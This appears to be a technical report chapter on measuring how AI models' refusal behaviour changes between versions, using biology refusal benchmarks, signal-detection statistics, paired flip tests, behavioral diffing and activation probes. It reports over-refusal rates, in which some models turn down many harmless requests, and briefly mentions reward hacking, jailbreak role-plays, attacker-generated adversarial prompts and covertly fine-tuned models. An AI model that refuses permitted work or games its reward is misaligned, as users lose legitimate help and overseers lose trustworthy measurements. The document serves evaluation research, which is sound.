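Tuning can inflate a score even if no test item enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions that all have a true pass rate of 90%, tests them on the same 500 prompts and releases the one with the best score. That version will score about 92.5% by chance alone. It would score about 90% on a held-out tier that played no part in the choice.

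A tester can look for contamination by keeping a released set and a held-out set of equal difficulty and comparing gains on the two. If a new version improves by 10 points on the released prompts and by two on the held-out ones, about eight of those 10 points probably come from exposure to the prompts or from tuning. Scale Labs keeps some of its prompts private for this reason.

Keeping a test secret helps less when a developer trains on very similar prompts, and it doesn't make an easy test harder. This fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. OpenAI goes further by holding out a source of prompts. Attacker models wrote the fixed set of adversarial prompts for GPT-6 Astra, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If a model does as well on that half as on the other, its robustness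 extends beyond the attacks it trained on. OpenAI also held out the attackers in the multi-turn test and describes them as quite different from the ones used in training.

### BioTIER

The most detailed tiered test of refusals so far covers biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a July paper from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, present 542 prompts in three risk sets:

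- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for all general users.
- Biomedical DURC has 149 prompts on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for general users, but verified scientists should be able to get answers.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts that models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or biosafety.

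Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and experts had to approve each prompt by consensus over three rounds of review. To catch models that rely on alarming words, the writers varied the tone, length and directness of the requests and left the organism out of some.

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt 10 times on each of 52 models. A request blocked by the provider's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the answer contained the specific content the user had asked for. An answer with that content counts as a non-refusal even if it includes many warnings, and a general or evasive answer counts as a refusal. The same rule applies to harmful and harmless prompts, as d′ requires. Under this rule, a safe completion is a success on the harmful sets, whereas a measure of outright refusals alone would score it as a failure.

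Scores on the 398 prompts that models should refuse ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there is no general ceiling. Eight Claude models scored above 90%, and Mistral's three models scored about 10%. A ceiling is starting to reappear among the highest-scoring models, where Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by 0.6 points, or two or three prompts.

#### The cost in harmless answers

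Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the Claude models that refused harmful prompts most often. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless set and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while Anthropic's other highly safeguarded models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that the strictest models show a limited trade-off, but that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without answering fewer harmless ones. Their best example of this is a later run of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusal rate was 28 points higher on high-risk prompts and almost unchanged on harmless ones.

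The published rates are precise enough to estimate d′ and c for several strong models. Where the paper gives only a range for the harmless prompts, the table shows that range.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 2.5 | −0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 2.5 | −0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 10.6–13.7% | 2.7–2.9 | −0.27 to −0.19 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2.2–4.7% | 2.5–2.9 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
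| GPT-5 | 73.4% | about 2% or less | 2.7 or more | 0.71 or more |

GPT-5's refusal rate on harmful prompts is 23 points lower than Sonnet 4.6's, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts at least as well. The models in this table differ mainly in how readily they refuse. Opus 4.8 does a little better than a fixed trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones would allow, since it refuses nearly as many harmful prompts as Sonnet 4.6 and about half as many harmless ones.

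An analysis of the models' refusal patterns on all 542 prompts gives a similar result. One component, which tracks how often a model refuses, accounts for 61% of the variation. A second component accounts for 10% and separates models that refuse mostly practical requests from those, like Anthropic's, that also refuse conceptual ones. But almost three-quarters of the prompts are harmful, so the main component reflects H much more than F.

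#### Where the tiers fall short

BioTIER's harmless prompts are less difficult than its harmful ones. They are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual, which Marshall and colleagues attribute mainly to the themes close to the boundary. A model could partly separate the two sets by these features. The overall harmless score also averages hard themes with easy ones. Sonnet 4.6's refusals cluster in the 10 themes close to the boundary. If the prompts are spread evenly across themes and all of its refusals fall in those 10, it refuses about 57% of the prompts there, compared with 24% of the whole set.

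Merging the two harmful sets into one score can also hide why a model scored low. A model that refuses every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answers every dual-use one would score 63%, below GPT-5. A developer might well have chosen that policy, since many people who ask dual-use questions are scientists. Separate scores for each tier would show whether a low result comes from a different policy or from missed dangers.

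Smaller groups of prompts can be even more useful. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the harmful prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A developer who knows this can write training data for that one topic instead of training the model to refuse more biology prompts in general.

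BioTIER has no jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so it measures recognition and policy but not persistence. It also has a set of prompts held out during development, which can be used to check later models for contamination, since AI developers can get access to the main set.

### Nine models that refuse the same dangerous prompts

On the biological research prompts in *RefusalBench*, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. The same nine refuse between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) of harmless ones.

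The clearly dangerous prompts are saturated for these models. Adding the share of harmless prompts refused (F) to the leaderboard's values of Youden's J gives the share of dangerous prompts refused (H), which is about 100% for eight of the nine models and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in refusals of harmless prompts could therefore come from poor detection or a low threshold for refusing.

The benchmark's three main tiers help separate these explanations. The benign, borderline and dual-use tiers have 47 prompts each, and each model answers every prompt five times. The last column below shows how well refusals separate the dual-use tier, treated as the harmful set, from the benign tier. Values are rough where a model refused 100%, because the loglinear correction applies.

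| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | d′, benign and dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 0.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 refuses 10 times as many benign prompts as Grok, but it separates benign from dual-use prompts at least as well, so its over-refusal comes from a low threshold for refusing. Anthropic could reduce the over-refusal by raising that threshold. Kimi barely separates the two tiers, so the same change would let through dual-use requests almost as fast as benign ones. Gemini treats most dual-use prompts like benign ones but still refuses nearly all clearly dangerous ones, so its low separation isn't necessarily a fault if the policy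 is to help with dual-use research.

For some models, refusal rates on harmless prompts differ greatly between the two biology benchmarks. GPT-5.5 refuses 58% of harmless prompts on *RefusalBench* and Kimi K2.6 refuses 91%, but each refuses about 2% or fewer on BioTIER. *RefusalBench* matches its harmless prompts to its riskier ones much more closely than BioTIER does. The benchmarks also used different judges, and the teams may have accessed the models differently. An over-refusal rate in biology is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set of harmless prompts was used.

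### Whether a weighted average can hide the trade

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. It combines five evaluations: its own versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and a new adversarial test. Models get harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type, and the score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusal:

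S = wH + (1 − w)(1 − F)

Here w is the weight on refusal. If refusal counts twice as much as compliance (w = 2/3), a program that refuses everything scores only 67 out of 100, so the average penalizes the most extreme case. But a real model's score still improves whenever F rises by less than two points for each one-point rise in H.

Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 on a hard tier and a neutral threshold. It refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones, so it scores 84. Its developer then lowers the threshold until H is 91% and F is 26%. The score goes up to 85.5, although the model is no better at detecting harm and now refuses 10 more harmless requests in every hundred. The score keeps rising until c reaches

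c* = ln[(1 − w)/w] / d′

which is −0.35 in this example. The result depends on d′. For a model with a d′ of 3.80, the best threshold is −0.18, so a developer who starts from neutral has little to gain from wider refusal. The average is therefore most likely to reward wider refusal on hard tiers, where d′ is lower.

BioTIER's results show how much the ranking depends on the weight. With equal weights, Grok 4.20 would score 88–89 and Sonnet 4.6 would score 86. Doubling the weight on refusal would put Sonnet ahead, 90 to 85–86. The weight expresses how much worse it is to help with something dangerous than to turn away a legitimate user, so neither ranking is wrong. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, which is a fair reason to favor refusal. A developer comparing two versions still needs H and F separately for each tier. Averaging over several evaluations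 shrinks changes further. If the five evaluations count equally, a five-point gain on the only unsaturated one adds one point to the index.

### OpenAI's challenging prompts

OpenAI replaced its standard safety tests because models had nearly saturated them. Its newer Production Benchmarks use conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The score is the share of answers that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, measured without the extra safeguards in its products. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

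Even these prompts don't always reveal a difference between successive versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous ChatGPT model in most categories of disallowed content, though gore was an exception.

OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on October 7 and again included an evaluation with challenging prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the accompanying safety report. For the separate tests in biology and chemistry, Bao Yilong (2026), in *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks*, an article in Chinese on the news site Wallstreetcn, gives the scores of both versions:

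| Biology and chemistry prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Severe threats | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| Dual-use | 0.945 | 0.971 |

If the scores are pass rates, failures on severe threats fell by more than half, from 4.6% to 2.0%. Detecting a change of that size with 80% power would take about 740 prompts per version, and detecting the change on dual-use prompts would take about 930. Both scores rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to better recognition or to more caution about biology in general. Cybersecurity scores stayed about the same, so the new version did not become more cautious everywhere.

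A matched set of harmless biology questions would help decide between these explanations. The closest evidence is a chart in the GPT-6 Astra card that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both, and Bao reports that GPT-6 Sol carries over Astra's safety improvements. This makes it less likely that wider refusal is the whole explanation, although the chart isn't specific to biology. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same weights can therefore have two refusal thresholds, so testers have to keep the flag setting the same when they compare versions.

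### The selection trap

Tests built from a model's failures are biased against that model. If a new tier contains only prompts that the old version got wrong, the old version starts with a score of zero. Any new version will look better, even if its true failure rate is the same.

Part of the effect is chance, because a model can answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next. Suppose a developer runs the old version once on 10,000 harmful prompts and keeps the ones it fails:

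| Type of prompt | Number | Chance of failure on each run | Failures on first run | Same prompts failed again on second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent weak spots | 200 | 90% | 180 | 162 |
| Occasional failures | 800 | 30% | 240 | 72 |
| Rare slips | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.1% | 510 | 235 |

The 510 failures become the hard tier. When the developer runs the unchanged model on them again, it fails only 235, so its score rises from 0% to 54%.

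The rest of the effect comes from real differences in where models are weak. Imagine a new version that also fails 5.1% of the full pool, but on prompts unrelated to the old version's failures. It will fail about 5.1% of the hard tier and score 95%. In general, if p is the old version's chance of failing a prompt and q is the new version's, the new version's expected failure rate on the tier is

E[pq] / E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q) / E[p]

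where E is the average over the whole pool and Cov is the covariance, which is high when the two versions tend to fail the same prompts. The lower the overlap, the better the new version looks. Successive versions usually share many weaknesses, so a real score would probably fall somewhere between 54% and 95%. A genuine halving of the failure rate would be hard to pick out against differences of that size.

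OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected on its fixed set of adversarial prompts, because the attackers were instructed to jailbreak past GPT models. The gap between those models and Astra therefore reflects both real progress and how the prompts were selected. Using a held-out attacker doesn't separate the two, because that attacker's prompts can still be aimed at Astra's predecessors even though Astra hasn't trained on them.

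The problem is worse when a developer builds both tiers this way, using harmful prompts that the old version answered and harmless prompts that it refused. The old version then has an H of 0% and an F of 100%. A new version that is no better overall will have a higher H and a lower F, which is normally the clearest sign of better detection.

Running the old version again on the selected prompts removes only the part of its disadvantage that is due to chance. A better method is to split the prompt pool at random before looking at results. The developer uses one half to find the topics or styles in which the old version often fails, then takes all the matching prompts from the other half, including those the old version would pass. If the old version fails 20% of the prompts on some topic, it scores about 80% on a tier built from that topic instead of zero. This still favors a new version whose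 weaknesses have moved to other topics, so the developer should also use the first half to find the new version's weak topics and include them in the tier.

Another option is to collect prompts that several models fail, excluding the two versions being compared from the selection. OR-Bench-Hard does roughly this for harmless prompts, although it is still unfair to the models used to select them. The selecting models should come from different developers, because a model closely related to the old version is likely to share its weaknesses and reintroduce the bias.

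A developer who has built a tier from the old version's failures can measure the selection bias by testing an unrelated model that fails about as often as the old version on the full pool. If that model also scores 90% on the tier, the new version's 90% is not evidence of progress.

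## Comparing two versions answer by answer

Suppose two versions of a model each fail 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts, so both score 99.0%. They may fail the same 10, or the new version may have fixed all 10 old failures and introduced 10 others. A prompt on which the two versions get different labels is called a flip. The first case has no flips and the second has 20. A tester can count flips only by keeping the label for every prompt as well as the totals.

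Ordinary updates turn many right answers into wrong ones. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these changes negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared successive versions of small open models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), an earlier study of commercial models, found that when an update raised overall accuracy, it still broke at least one correct answer 87.9% of the time. Sheng and Lu also found that no signal they tested, such as the model's confidence, predicted which answers would flip for every task and update, so testers have to run both versions.

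### Flips on harmful and harmless prompts

Suppose a developer has two candidate updates, one sharper and one warier, and tests each on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. On the harmful prompts, both updates produce the same table:

| 1,000 harmful prompts | Update refuses | Update does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version refuses** | 966 | 4 |
| **Old version does not refuse** | 16 | 14 |

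The old version refuses 970 of these prompts and each update refuses 982, fixing 16 failures and introducing four. Only the harmless prompts separate the two updates:

| 1,000 harmless prompts | Sharper update refuses | Sharper update answers | Warier update refuses | Warier update answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version refuses** | 22 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| **Old version answers** | 6 | 954 | 32 | 928 |

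The sharper update mostly flips to refusing on harmful prompts and to answering on harmless ones, which indicates better detection. The warier update mostly flips to refusing on both, which indicates wider refusal. The warier update's discriminability, d′, is about 3.6, the same as the old version's.

The tables also show how many answers flipped in each direction, which the two refusal rates do not. If training only lowered the refusal threshold, without changing how the model ranked the prompts by perceived harm, every flip would go from answered to refused. The warier update has six flips in the other direction, four on harmful prompts and two on harmless ones, so either training reordered a few prompts or chance played a part. Many flips in both directions within one set would suggest that training changed which prompts the model treats as harmful, even if H and F barely changed.

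Testers should label safe completions separately when they build these tables. With three labels (refusal, safe completion and unsafe answer), the table has nine cells, and the developer can see how many of the earlier version's refusals became unsafe answers in the later one.

When both versions answer nearly all the harmful prompts safely, only the table for harmless prompts can show much change. Al Hasan and Biswas found this with Meta's models on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%, while over-refusal rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. That rise is a net figure, so the share of prompts that flipped could be much larger.

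### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. Let b be the number of failures that the new version fixed and c the number that it introduced. If the update made no overall difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The expected value of b is then (b + c)/2, with a variance of (b + c)/4. Squaring the distance between b and its expected value and dividing by the variance gives

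χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For the 16 failures fixed and four introduced in the example,

χ² = (16 − 4)² / (16 + 4) = 144 / 20 = 7.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 7.2 corresponds to p ≈ 0.007. With few flips, testers should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses the exact test below 25 flips. In this example, the exact test gives p ≈ 0.012.

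Comparing only the totals would have missed this improvement. The old version failed 3.0% of the harmful prompts and the update failed 1.8%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference is 1.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.08). McNemar's test detects the change because it leaves out the 980 prompts on which the versions agree, including 14 that both fail.

Pairing the answers doesn't remove the ceiling, however. A significant result at the 5% level requires at least six answers to change between versions, even if they all change in the same direction.

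The test also measures only the net change. If the new version fixes 10 failures and introduces 10 others, χ² is zero even though 20 results changed. Testers should also report the churn rate, (b + c)/n, which is the share of all n prompts whose result changed.

In a paired comparison of AI agents, few apparent changes may be distinguishable from chance. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behavior fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly beyond chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT models rose by 14.9 percentage points.

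### Separating real flips from randomness

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. If the model fails a prompt with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If a test has 100 prompts that the model fails 30% of the time, about 42 of them would have different results in two runs of the same model.

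In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this effect on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). A judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the likeliest word, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label, partly because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

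The judge also caused some flips. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels to the identical answers for nine of the prompts, or nearly 6%.

The instability was concentrated in certain topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable (fewer than 16 of a prompt's 20 answers had the same label), but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Many flips on copyright prompts after an update may well be random, while even a few on self-harm prompts are worth a closer look.

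Random flips go in both directions equally often on average, so they don't bias McNemar's test towards either version, but they make a real change harder to detect and inflate the churn rate. Testers can reduce these problems by running each prompt several times on both versions. If the old version refuses a prompt in nine of 10 runs and the new one in two of 10, chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.5% of the time. A fall from nine refusals to seven could easily be chance. To test the overall change, a tester should average the runs for each prompt and use the prompt as the unit of analysis, because repeated runs of one prompt don't count as separate prompts.

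*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared versions of small models on 2,000 academic questions, with 10 runs per question. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B. Cacioli classified 306 questions as reliably improved and 254 as reliably worse. McNemar's formula gives χ² = 4.8 for those counts, so the net gain is probably real, but it is small compared with the changes in each direction. Law questions got worse on balance, while physics, psychology and economics questions improved.

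Cacioli also checked how well single runs detect such changes, using Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that repeated sampling marked as changed, and 83 of the 329 flips they showed were within the noise. These figures depend on a lenient criterion that counted a difference of two answers in 10 as reliable. An unchanged question with a 50% pass rate would show at least that much difference about half the time, so some of the 179 "missed" changes were probably noise. The Qwen result is more robust because the median change among its reliably changed questions was nine answers in 10.

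The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run at temperature 0 matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, one run matched on 90.3% and three runs on 94.8%.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends running a null test before comparing versions. The tester samples the old model twice and compares the samples as if they came from different versions. Any difference between these samples is noise, and the difference between the old and new versions has to exceed it to count as a real change. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used similar baselines to check whether an API still served the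 same model.

### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

A paired table can show only changes that its labels describe. Behavioral diffing looks for other differences in the answers themselves. It is a form of model diffing, the search for differences between two models, and it works on closed models because it needs only their text. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two ways of doing it in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Both methods start by giving both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

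The method based on a language model has four steps:

1. For each prompt, a language model reads both answers and lists how they differ.
2. A program groups similar differences from across the prompts.
3. A language model summarizes each group as a single hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the version that most of the differences in the group point to, and drops the group if fewer than 65% of them agree.

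The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It converts each activation x into a much longer list of numbers a, and then reconstructs x from the list:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes lists with many nonzero entries. As a result, each position in the list, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

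Kempf and colleagues adapted their diffing method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In the original method, a third model, the reader, processes both versions' answers, and a sparse autoencoder records which features the answers activate. The features whose frequency differs most between the versions become candidate differences, which a language model labels and turns into hypotheses. The activations come from the reader, so the method doesn't compare the internals of the two versions.

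Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 fresh prompts. A judge saw each hypothesis with a pair of answers in random order and decided which answer fitted it better, if either did. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applied, and accuracy is how often the judge then picked the answer from the right version. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model's hypotheses were broader, while the autoencoder's often described particular words or symbols.

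In the study's comparison of real releases, both methods found undocumented differences between the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The preview used more tables, which appeared in the autoencoder method's results as more frequent pipe and hyphen characters. By direct count, the share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, from 5.2% to 11.1%. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. These findings are useful to anyone whose software depends on the model's format, but none concerns safety.

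### Diffs aimed at safety

The same study shows how style can crowd out a safety change. Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The language-model method found that the copy gave unethical or dangerous advice, with an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. It also found that the copy gave shorter answers, with a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. An earlier way of ranking hypotheses combines the two measures:

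score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The shorter answers score 0.73 and the dangerous advice scores 0.03. A developer who reads only the top of a list ranked by score could miss the dangerous advice, the one finding that should stop a release.

One remedy is to tell the comparing model what to look for. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Luna compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, one category of harm at a time, and report only changes in safety-related behavior. The instructions tell Luna to distinguish new disclaimers or refusal wording from substantive changes. They also tell it to treat an isolated example as an exception, which makes the summary steadier but could hide a rare and serious failure.

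Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, edited 10 facts in Llama 3 8B and compared its free-form answers before and after. The edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception, but a conventional benchmark of yes-or-no questions on the same subjects had shown almost no shift.

OpenAI compares versions on real conversations. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and has the unreleased model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Graders then estimate how often each kind of misbehavior will occur after release. When the real frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.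 Predictions from OpenAI's challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. That result is consistent with the bias that arises when developers build a test from an old model's failures.

The method greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", a type of reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, especially in how tools behave.

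Even the real rate is far too low for an ordinary diff to detect. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 70% chance of containing no cases. A tester would need about 8,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Regression testing

Software engineers have long used regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to check that working features still work. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied this idea to language model updates and found negative flips even after very slight changes in training.

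Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a tool that automatically compares two versions of a text classifier. It stores the accepted version's answers to a fixed set of examples and to altered copies that should get the same label, such as copies with extra spaces. It then runs the new version on the same set and blocks the release if results on an important check get much worse. In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share that passed the extra-spaces check fell from 69% to 45%.

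A safety version of this test could combine harmful requests that the old model refuses with misspelled or reworded copies, and check whether the new model still refuses them all. Hossain and colleagues compare versions only on examples that both get right. This isolates sensitivity to such changes in wording but leaves out original examples on which only one version is right, so a developer also needs the paired table.

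*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that proposes new instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and uses a release gate to check each one for unsafe behavior and refusals of harmless requests before accepting it. The gate compares only items scored under both versions. It accepted two of eight candidates. One cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% without changing unsafe behavior, and the other cut unsafe behavior from 1.1% to zero without changing refusals. The rejected candidates included two that would have raised unsafe behavior to 2.2% and 3.3%.

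These decisions probably depended on very few answers. One failure in about 90 items would give a rate of 1.1%, and McNemar's test can't distinguish one or two flipped answers from chance. A gate this strict makes sense if the developer would rather reject a good update than accept a bad one, but passing it is weak evidence of improvement.

### The limits of comparing answers

A diff can find a change only if the prompts elicit it. Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither diffing method found the assumption, because few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and the model rarely showed it even on those. A safety diff therefore needs both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

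The diffing tool can have gaps too. Jiang and colleagues used a public autoencoder with 65,536 features but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that its maker, Goodfire, had removed many features related to harm. Kempf and colleagues used a public autoencoder for the same layer of the same reader model, so the autoencoder method may be weakest on harmful content, which is what a safety tester cares about.

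Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen 3.5 9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Testers should therefore compare versions in both modes. They should also look at each kind of behavior separately, because Kaplan found that the change would not have shown up in one overall score.

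Pope and colleagues have a second model test each hypothesis on fresh prompts, without telling it which version wrote the answer. Testing many hypotheses at once produces false discoveries. If two versions are identical and a tester checks 135 proposed differences at the 5% level, about seven will pass by chance. Pope and colleagues limit this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted differences should then be false.

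This filter passed none of 135 hypotheses about the values and personality of a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts asking for facts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, mostly because the model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. The first result alone would have suggested that the training had no side effects.

A real and well-described difference between versions may have nothing to do with safety training. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both families, the newer model refused less often and gave harmful answers more often. That could mean a higher refusal threshold, but the study included no harmless prompts to test this. Some of the human raters also changed between the two rounds.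 Ford and colleagues tested the models through their public APIs and acknowledge that they can't trace the differences to a particular change in training or rule out a separate moderation filter.

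## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse inside the model

Comparing answers can show that a new version refuses a disguised request that the old version answered, but not whether training taught the model to recognize the disguise or to refuse requests it already represented as harmful. Researchers who have the model's weights can try to tell which happened from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

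### Four combinations

A model's representation of a request and its answer to that request don't always match:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Represented as harmful** | A plain request for bomb-making instructions | The same request inside a role-play that gets past the model's training |
| **Represented as harmless** | A question about killing a Python process that the model turns down anyway | A request for a cake recipe |

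The representation can also be wrong. A model may represent a malware request as harmless because it looks like a routine coding exercise, and then answer it. This failure and the role-play both lower the harmful-refusal rate, H, but they need different remedies. The model needs more or better safety data if the representation is poor, whereas the developer has to repair the link between the representation and refusal if the representation is sound. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, draws the same distinction for its own results because refusal rates alone can't show which failure occurred.

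"Improved risk detection" can therefore mean a better representation or a better link, and either one raises discriminability, d′. Suppose a model's internal harm scores separate harmful from harmless requests by 3.80 standard deviations, but its refusals also depend on irrelevant features such as tone. If those features add as much random variation as the harm scores already have,

d′ = 3.80 / √(1 + 1) = 2.69

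If training halves the standard deviation of that extra variation,

d′ = 3.80 / √(1 + 0.25) = 3.40

The new version's refusals are more accurate, although it represents harm exactly as well as before.

### Directions in a model's activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction for some property, they run the model on prompts with the property and prompts without it, average the activations for each group at one layer and token, and subtract:

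v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives v a length of 1. The projection h·v measures how far an activation h lies along v. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from activations, either with a projection like this one or with weights learned from labeled examples.

A projection can show that two groups of prompts differ, but not that the difference affects the answer. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes the direction altogether:

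steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

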